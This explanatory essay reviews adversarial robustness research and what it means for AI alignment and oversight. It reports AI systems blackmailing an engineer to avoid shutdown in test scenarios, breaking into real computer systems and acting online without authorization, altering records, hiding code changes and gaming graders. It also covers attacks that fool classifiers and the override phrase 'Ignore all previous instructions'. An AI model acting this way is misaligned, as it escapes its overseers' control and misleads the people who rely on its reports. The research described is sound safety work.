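Developers can manage over-optimization if they can measure true quality independently, because they can stop optimizing near the point where quality peaks. That point is much harder to find when the work is too difficult for people to judge, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

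### Did superhuman skill make a Go program robust?

A helper that is far more capable than people might make too few errors to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested a version of this idea on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to judge positions and searches through continuations before each move. With enough search, it plays far better than any human.

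The researchers trained an adversary by repeatedly playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. With less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

Even amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring before KataGo reacts. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs.

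This is also relevant to amplification, which FAR.AI's researchers compare to KataGo's search. Both run a network many times to get a better result than a single run would give. More search made KataGo harder to beat but couldn't fully make up for the network's errors in evaluating rings of stones.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each.

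The program trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defense had used, it won 92% of games with a slightly different ring. Another adversary won 91% with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

The second defense alternated between training an adversary and retraining the program against it, for nine rounds. After each round, the program won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had just faced in training, given enough search. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, then won 81% of games. Its win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games against a far deeper search. The third defense replaced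 KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and the new program lost 78% of games to another ring attack.

In *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, a discussion of the results, KataGo's developer explained why learning about some rings doesn't teach the program about the rest. Rings differ in size, in what lies inside them, in how much open space each group has, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Rings are also rare when the program plays against itself, so it gets little practice with them. An adversary needs only one combination that the program misjudges.

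Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. They suggested developing faster attacks, or training a program against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the second approach in a two-player game. The training made some agents harder to exploit, but a new agent trained to exploit them learned to beat every one.

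Go should be an easy case for defenders, because the rules limit the possible moves, the winner is clear, and the program exists to play well against adversaries. If a superhuman program fails even at Go, developers can't assume that a capable helper will withstand a new search for its errors.

### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a story-writing system extremely reliable. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed the next one. A classifier rejected the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury, and the model tried again until the classifier accepted one. They chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes because people can usually recognize an injury but can't define it with a formula.

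Researchers hired people to write descriptions of injuries that a classifier would miss, had GPT-3 paraphrase these examples, and retrained the classifier on them. Later they gave the writers a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

Even before this adversarial training, a strict classifier threshold cut the share of sentences with injuries from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the quality of the stories hardly suffered. Adversarial training did not measurably change the 0.003% rate, but it slowed deliberate attacks. Ziegler and colleagues report that the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

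The classifier missed an injury about once in 30,000 sentences when nothing was searching for its errors, but a person with the right tool could find an error in under half an hour. A developer who only filters the story model's ordinary output can rely on the low failure rate. The paper also mentions training the story model to satisfy the classifier, which could save time. That would turn the classifier into a reward model, and the developer could no longer safely rely on its low failure rate.

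That September, Redwood Research, which ran the project, said that the work had fallen well short of its goal and that the original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes to get a sentence beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" past the classifier.

Redwood did not consider the project a clean negative result either, because the team could have executed it better. The classifier was a small model that failed to learn even from the adversarial examples it had. Most of those examples described borderline injuries, so it was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, which let writers reuse the same tricks.

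Redwood also thought it had chosen the wrong kind of task. The classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the catastrophes that worried the team most, such as an AI system hacking its own data center, require skill. A model skilled enough to do such a thing should also be able to refrain from it. If that is right, training a main model not to cause a catastrophe may be easier than building a filter that recognizes every description of one. Redwood had not yet tested this idea, and planned to try adversarial training on simpler tasks next.

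### Alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers

In March 2023, FAR.AI's researchers also estimated when robustness might be solved, by which they meant ruling out catastrophic exploitation. They gave a 20% chance that it would be solved before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

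An unexpected insight or steady progress could solve adversarial robustness early. After transformative AI arrives, companies would have far more money at stake, and AI systems could do some of the research. But attacks might improve as fast as defenses, and people can still be manipulated despite their intelligence. The odds are personal judgments from 2023, before most of the work on defending language models, so they are a poor basis for precise calculation. They do explain the researchers' strategy, because if the helpers for the first transformative systems have an 80% chance of being exploitable, it makes sense to look for alignment methods that work even with exploitable helpers.

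Fault-tolerant alignment aims to make it harder for the main model to exploit flaws in its helper models, much as developers limit what a computer program may do instead of trying to fix all its bugs. A developer could keep the main model from querying any helper that isn't needed for training. Several very different helpers could also check the same model, so that one might detect a problem when the others fail. This adds less safety than it might seem to, because adversarial examples often carry over between models. Developers could also start with imitation and add only a little optimization.

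The researchers' most specific idea was for developers to restore an earlier version of the main model after people correct the helper, then repeat the training. The final model then never receives a reward for exploiting the old error.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested parts of this approach by comparing several ways to continue training after updating the reward model. Training from other starting points often failed to recover from early over-optimization, which supports going back to the original model each time. Doing so was robust but limited how far the main model could be optimized.

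CaMeL also limits permissions, but it protects an agent from outsiders rather than a helper from the model it is training. The lie-detector study instead put a checking tool into training, where FAR.AI would prefer not to have one. These methods are useful, but nobody has yet combined them into a proven way to align a model that is more capable than its helpers.

### Does a helper need to withstand every attack?

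FAR.AI's analysis may overstate how robust helpers need to be. A reward model only has to judge the main model's current answers correctly, not every possible answer. If the main model learns to exploit an error, people can label the bad answers and update the reward model before the damage gets worse. Once training ends, developers can release the main model without the reward model, so nobody can exploit the reward model's remaining errors. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive, because people have to label more answers, but it doesn't make training fail.

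Some evidence supports this. In the study of iterated RLHF, over-optimization tended to decrease with each update as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, though the gains got smaller. The Go experiments also look less discouraging here, because KataGo usually learned to beat the adversary it had just played. Its later defeats came from new searches against the finished program, and a reward model isn't exposed to such searches if developers stop using it after training.

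FAR.AI's researchers agree that updating a helper during training gives it a chance to recover, but they worry that the main model will find errors faster than people can correct them. Whether people can keep up depends on how much the helper learns from each correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model has 1,000 exploitable errors. Ten rounds of labeling are enough if each round fixes 100 related errors, but if each fixes only one, people need 1,000 rounds and might as well score the answers themselves. KataGo's trouble with rings suggests that corrections may carry over poorly to related errors, though language models could be better at this.

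People also have to notice the error. In Go, they can see it from the final score, but human feedback is less dependable. FAR.AI's researchers cite systems that learned to look as if they were grasping an object when they weren't. When a person rewards that behavior, updating the reward model on that feedback makes the error worse.

The reply is therefore convincing for a reward model whose scores people can check often and accurately. It is much weaker for scalable oversight, because the helper is meant to judge work that people can't reliably check themselves. It doesn't apply to a filter that stays in use after training, because attackers can search for its errors for as long as it runs.

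## Does the lesson apply when nobody is attacking the model?

Much alignment research concerns models whose users want them to work. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent should not fake the test results, but the programmer isn't searching for a prompt that makes it do so. If only an attacker would ever write such a prompt, the agent may be safe to use despite its poor robustness, and we would learn little about its safety from a decade of broken defenses.

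The most serious objection to Carlini's comparison is that the lesson may not apply when nobody is attacking the model, and current models give this objection some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. AISI could jailbreak every system it tested at the time, so a model can evidently behave well in ordinary use without being robust to attack.

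### From adversaries to chance

Carlini answered the objection in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said he was worried about more than attackers, and used them to estimate the worst case. He argued that if someone trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model won't do it by accident, because the adversary would have found anything that chance could produce.

The argument rests on the fact that an average can't exceed a maximum. Let p(x) be the probability that input x turns up in ordinary use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Then

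$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x) \;\le\; \max_x f(x)$$

If even the worst input never makes the model fail, the failure rate in ordinary use must be zero. But when an attacker finds an input that always makes the model fail, the right-hand side is 1, and the formula is consistent with any failure rate in ordinary use.

A model can fail far more often when someone is attacking it than when nobody is. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 could always get the linear classifier for cats and dogs to call the cat a dog. If all the classifier's weights are the same size and a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the label changes less than once in 10¹⁸⁰ tries. Redwood's injury classifier is a less extreme case. It rarely missed an injury in ordinary output, but people who searched for its errors soon found them.

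Carlini argues that if no adversary can make a model fail, it won't fail when nobody is attacking it. This inference is valid, but its premise is hard to establish. Developers learn only that the testers they hired did not succeed, which doesn't show that no adversary could. Those testers may try 10,000 prompts, while a popular product handles billions. They search much more effectively than chance would, but they may be looking for the wrong thing.

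Testers may also try different inputs from those a model receives in use. Image classifiers trained to withstand tiny adversarial changes did worse in heavy fog than an undefended model. An agent that works for days in a company's files will encounter combinations of documents that no tester thought of.

A model might recognize that it is being tested. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this to malware that checks whether it is running on an analyst's simulated computer and behaves harmlessly if it is. Some ransomware also checks for a Russian keyboard and does nothing if it finds one. If a model can tell tests from real use, a tester who fails to provoke bad behavior has learned little about what the model will do after release.

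### How rare is rare enough?

A failure that almost never happens by chance can still matter if people use the model often enough. If each use independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for an AI judge's false alarms. The table shows this chance for a failure that happens once in a million uses on average.

| Independent uses | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one |
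|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 5 million | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | almost 100% |

To keep the chance of even one failure in a billion uses below 1%, a developer would need a failure rate of about one in 100 billion.

Ordinary testing can't confirm a rate that low. If a model passes n randomly chosen tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure, and one in 100 billion takes about 300 billion. Adversaries can find failures that random testing would miss, which is a good reason to hire them even when no attack is likely. The developer still has to estimate how often each failure would occur in ordinary use.

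The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but failures among copies of one model often aren't. Suppose a faulty web page has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing during a million uses, and makes 1,000 agents fail together if it appears. The average is still one failure per million uses, but the chance of any failure drops from 63% to 0.1%. The developer would probably see nothing wrong for a long time and then have 1,000 failures at once.

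How much rare failures matter depends on the harm they cause. A developer can tolerate a thousand wrong answers about film trivia in a billion uses, but probably not a thousand deleted databases. For the worst outcomes, even one failure may be too many, in which case rare failures matter almost as much as they would with an attacker.

Some failures that happen without an attacker are probably not that rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm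 in pursuit of a narrow task. These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a model would do this for an ordinary customer. But the models went beyond what the testers had authorized without anyone searching for a prompt to make them do it.

### Training on the test

Image defenses also had a weakness that doesn't depend on attackers. They did well on the tests their developers used and badly on others. Alignment training could have the same weakness even if every user is friendly.

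Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier research had put models in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

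The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well. This barely helped. They then generated better examples by instructing the AI to think about its ethical obligations, and removed the instruction before training. In the new examples, the AI explained why it refused, and training on them worked much better.

The other approach gave the dilemma to the user instead of the AI. A user describes a situation in which breaking a rule or evading oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gives advice. The AI has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, so these conversations look very different from the tests.

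| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look equally good in the table. But on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehavior, the model trained on advice did best, while training on similar dilemmas brought no improvement. A developer who saw only the three tests would have had little reason to prefer training on advice.

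Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods.

Much of the benefit came from the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. (The rules behind the jailbreak filters are a different document.) Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behavior on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

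Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned from other text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, the model behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when that AI had another name. The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

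The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from examples of good behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values, so the examples alone did not determine which values they would apply elsewhere.

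These results partly repeat the pattern from image defenses, because training on the test produced a good score and little else. But Kutasov and colleagues also found training that carried over, which few developers of image defenses managed. Their task was easier, because they tested with an audit rather than against an attacker searching for whatever errors remained. They caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations, and that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

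### Learning to please the grader

A model can also score well because it has learned what its grader rewards. Training against a learned helper can produce this behavior by favoring answers that exploit the helper's errors. A model that infers what a grader rewards can even adapt to one it did not encounter in training. In one evaluation, a prompt asked a version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number but included a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

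Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, built a test for this tendency. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in code, while users prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. If f is the first way of writing the loop, the measure is

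$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{user wants } f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the user would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero. The grader and the user need conflicting tastes because a model told only about the grader's taste might infer that the user shares it.

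Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed near zero, so the model hadn't become more obedient to everyone.

They then asked whether honesty also depended on the grader. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version was much less affected by this belief.

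To check the measure, the researchers tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model that had learned to cheat less thoroughly changed much less, as expected.

The o3 results show what reinforcement learning can do without safety training, not how the released model behaves. But they raise a problem for every alignment test. A model that is honest because it thinks honesty earns a reward will pass an honesty test, but may stop being honest once it believes nobody is grading. Its score, like a jailbreak defense's score on a fixed list of attacks, may not predict what happens outside the test, even though nobody is attacking the model.

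### How far does alignment training carry over?

Other results from 2026 are more encouraging. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model as usual but included a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating in unrelated areas. The model was also harder to push into harmful behavior with hostile prompts, though this doesn't show how it would do against an attacker who adapted to it.

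The number of benchmarks used during development seems to matter. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including flattery and deception, in small open models. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and, in most cases, in open-ended audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

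A method can also stop working when it is moved to a larger system. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments. One method scored 0.78 in the research setting, on a scale where 0 means no better than the weaker model and 1 means as good as training on correct answers. The same method improved a production model by only half a point out of 100, which was within the noise. The researchers suspected a fault in how they had applied it.

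People at Anthropic were still dissatisfied in December 2026, when Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This need not contradict the results of Kutasov and colleagues. They chose their case study to present methods that had worked surprisingly well, while Lindsey described the general experience that led the interpretability team to change its research.

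More varied training may not be a complete answer either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) models mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more variety, for the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work everywhere. Honesty might be one such strategy, but finding out what the grader rewards is another. Better scores on dozens of graded tests can't by themselves distinguish the two, so developers also need tests like Højmark's that change what the model believes about its grader.

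### Text, forbidden outputs and retraining

People who doubt the comparison also point out that language models differ from image classifiers. For example, text is discrete, which makes attacks that follow the gradient less effective. Carlini agreed that this might make language models easier to defend, since a thousand-word prompt offers far fewer choices than an image with a million adjustable values. There are still too many prompts to check, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens.

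Carlini was more concerned about evaluation. He could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but knew of nobody who could do that for a language model. This difficulty also weakens his argument that resisting attacks is evidence a model won't fail by chance, because a failed attack is only good evidence of safety if the attack was strong. Discrete text makes it harder to attack a model using gradients, but ordinary users don't use gradients, so it does nothing to reduce the failures they run into.

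Another difference is that some outputs should never appear, whatever the input. The right label for a picture depends on what it shows, but no prompt makes weapon instructions acceptable. Rando and colleagues point out that this leaves no natural limit on how an attacker can change the input, though it also lets the defender filter the output.

That advantage covers few of the failures in ordinary use that worry alignment researchers. Deleting a file is right if the user asked for it and wrong otherwise. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog found agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. A false record can look just like a true one, so a filter would need information about what actually happened.

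Having no attacker helps most after deployment, when developers can retrain a model on the failures they see. Against attackers, retraining often fixes one trick but leaves similar ones. Williams-King and colleagues report that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months. Friendly users don't look for a new trick after a fix. Suppose that ten common situations cause 90% of a model's failures and a thousand rare ones cause the rest. Fixing the ten cuts ordinary failures by 90%, and they stay down as long as people use the model in the same way. An attacker can still make the model fail by using any of the rare situations.

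Retraining doesn't always remove the fault, though. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) is about unwanted habits, including blackmail in a contrived scenario, that Google's Gemini had picked up from examples written by another model. Deleting a small set of the examples didn't remove the blackmail, but having a different model write the answers did. A developer also has to notice a failure before fixing it, which is harder when an agent alters records or hides its changes.

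## How should alignment researchers choose problems in light of this record?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised researchers to avoid problems they can't solve without also solving adversarial examples. This rules out some projects but doesn't help them choose among the rest. Other researchers have proposed rules for choosing, which sometimes conflict.

### A stated purpose and a measurable goal

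Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for research on attacks and defenses: studying a real security weakness and understanding the problem scientifically. They ask researchers to state which reason motivates each paper, and readers to judge it accordingly. A paper about a real weakness doesn't need exact definitions. If someone tricks a deployed chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, the finding matters even though nobody can define "harmful" precisely. A paper meant to improve understanding should instead study a narrow, formal sub-problem, as image researchers did with small perturbation budgets, so that others can compare results and build on them.

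Rando and colleagues concede that researchers may fail to solve the formal sub-problems too, but argue that anyone who can't make progress on a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving the broad one. This argument is plausible for attempts to make a model itself robust, but less so for attempts to secure a whole system. CaMeL blocks some prompt injections without making any model harder to fool, and Anthropic's filters slowed attackers without a formal definition of harm.

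*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues for choosing narrower problems. Many current tests combine everything from toxic language to copyright in one score. If a developer never forbade a model to copy text, the model will fail the copyright part even without an attack. Schwinn's group would rather test one behavior at a time, such as whether an attack can make a model use slurs. Detecting a slur is much easier than judging whether an answer is harmful, so researchers wouldn't need an AI judge.

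The group also suggests training a model to hide a key and reveal it only in response to one secret phrase. As with Zimmermann's planted adversarial examples, researchers know that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to find it must be too weak. The group recommends that academics work mainly on open models and shared leaderboards, and that reviewers value comparable results more than breaking the newest product.

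Schwinn's group itself raises the main objection, which is that simple problems drift away from real threats. People discovered that most leading models would comply with harmful requests written in the past tense, which automated attacks had not revealed. Some image defenses that withstood small perturbations failed against simple color changes. Models also improve so quickly that a solution to a simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

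The image record supports both the proposal and the objection. The small-perturbation problem was precise enough that researchers who re-tested a defense could show it had failed, but the problem also kept researchers working on a threat that few real attackers pose. A simple test is therefore useful for rejecting defenses, but passing it is a poor reason to deploy one.

### Is robustness itself still worth studying?

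In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues had earlier listed robustness among the problems that most needed work. They argued that a network that scores how well an AI system serves human goals must withstand that system's attempts to raise the score, and that attackers will evade fragile detectors of malware and intruders.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the research to become broader, though. They suggested studying attacks that people can see, attacks that the defender hasn't anticipated, and attackers who can send only a few queries. Defenders could also use more of what real systems have. For instance, a self-driving car could check for inconsistencies between the images from its cameras. They also wanted researchers to start early, because flaws can take a long time to surface. In the 19th century, a peer-reviewed proof of the four color theorem,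 which is about coloring maps, stood for years before someone found the mistake.

This is compatible with Carlini's later advice. Some people can work on robustness because it matters, while others try to design alignment methods that don't depend on that work succeeding.

Stanislav Fort, who found the bug in the re-test of "Ensemble everything everywhere", makes a more ambitious argument in a 2024 lecture titled *Adversarial attacks as a baby version of a(g)i alignment*. In vision, people try to teach a machine how they recognize a cat, and in alignment they try to teach it what they value. They can't write down either one, so they rely on training, which works well on average but leaves mismatches that are almost impossible to find by chance and easy to find by searching. Fort thinks researchers have to solve the vision problem on the way to alignment, since it is narrower and has good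 benchmarks. Fort also thinks a solution exists, because no small change to a picture of a cat seems to make a person see a rocket.

The similarity between adversarial robustness and alignment is a good reason to try ideas on images first, but it doesn't show that alignment research has to wait until robustness is solved. A system could misread an altered photograph and still pursue the right goals. A method that works on images may also fail on language models, as adversarial training partly did.

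Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed their own defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). It needed no adversarial training, so it would have taken much less compute to train than the leading method. Unusually, when the researchers started from a plain gray image and altered it until the model gave a chosen label, the result looked to people like what the label named. This suggested that the model relied on the same features as people and that attackers' programs could follow its gradient.

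Zhang and colleagues first tried Zimmermann's test on the original evaluation, which passed only 60% of the time. They then improved the attack in steps. The table gives the defense's accuracy on 100 test images after each step. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
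| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, made on a copy that simply averages the layers' predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Every step used a known technique. The final CIFAR-10 figure is far below the 44% that the 2017 method from Madry's group scores under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained with the released code. The original paper reported higher scores for larger models and for a combination with adversarial training, but those models were not public.

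In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) replied to the first, faulty version of the re-test. Fort attacked a stronger version of the defense within the proper budget and measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a result Fort calls preliminary. Fort also found that some successful attacks changed what people saw. When a lecture audience had to choose from a short list of labels, most called an altered picture of a house a road, as the model had. Two pictures shown to one audience are weak evidence, but Bartoldson's group also found that a budget of 8/255 is too large for some pictures.

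The defense still has little robustness in the corrected re-test. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks that look meaningful to people don't show that a model is robust, and an earlier defense, ME-Net, had misled researchers in the same way. The failure counts against this defense rather than against Fort's reasons for studying images. The dispute also illustrates one of those reasons. Within about four months of the defense's publication, others had found its weakness and Fort had found the attackers' bug, because anyone could measure how much a picture had changed.

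### Problems that better models will not solve

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues propose choosing problems that will remain as models become more capable. The title refers to presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety. To find out which safety benchmarks allow this, they measured how closely scores on each one track general ability.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on a common scale. They then calculated the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum, the capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties it is

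$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety. Two models differ by one rank each, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite ones give −100%. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low.

The table shows their robustness results. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to be less robust.

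| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos and rewordings that fooled older models | 65.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks made of odd strings found with gradients | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote | −31.4% |
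| Gradient attack on ImageNet | Small changes within a budget of 8/255 | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |

Questions that fooled older models had become ordinary tests of ability, which developers could expect to pass by training a bigger model, but jailbreaks and gradient attacks had not. For the vision tests, Ren and colleagues measured capability by ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The gradient attack row covers 63 adversarially trained models, so some of its negative correlation may come from the tradeoff between ordinary and robust accuracy.

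The method has limits. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark isn't necessarily good because its scores have a low correlation with capabilities. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safeguards, so a high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes safety. The method can also give a misleading picture of a research field if the benchmarks don't measure what the field is trying to achieve. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for two sets of hard questions used in research on scalable oversight, and concluded that developers could easily use such benchmarks for safetywashing. But answering more of the questions correctly doesn't show that a person could supervise the model.

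The more serious gap for choosing problems is that the rule ignores whether anyone can make progress. Robustness to small perturbations ranks high under it, yet researchers failed to solve that problem in a decade. Carlini's advice has the opposite gap, because a problem can be easy to solve but not worth solving. Someone who follows both would look for problems that persist in better models but don't require a model to withstand every attack. Flattery may be one, since more capable models did clearly worse on a benchmark of whether models repeat the user's preferred answer, with a correlation of −66.8%.

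### What changes when AI research is cheap?

AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, often with proofs that a computer can check. If a proof passes the check, it doesn't matter how many failed attempts came before or who made them. A program can't check a new defense this way unless the defense comes with a certificate, because testing can confirm that a particular attack worked but not that every possible attack will fail.

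*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with plans to let AI agents do alignment research. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. People often get such judgments wrong, and if developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the agents' remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

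Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five pass it is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. But suppose the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all five pass the model if it is. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at least 5%, or 5,000 times as high, although each test is as accurate as before. Copies of one AI model share training data and weights, so their research is especially likely to have errors in common.

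Agents already do well on alignment problems that have benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared their agents' training methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten alignment failures the agents worked on. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

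The comparison favors the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the people could not. The winning score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the winner would look about eight points better than it was. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The researchers guarded against inflated scores by testing the chosen methods on audits not used to select them.

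That protects against luck, but it doesn't replace an adaptive attack. For jailbreaks, the agents tried to improve scores against three kinds of known attack.

Agents can also help with adaptive attacks. *Claudini* argues that automated attack research should be the minimum test for any new defense. Its agents developed attack algorithms on unrelated models, and the algorithms also worked on Meta SecAlign. A defense that passes this test may still be weak.

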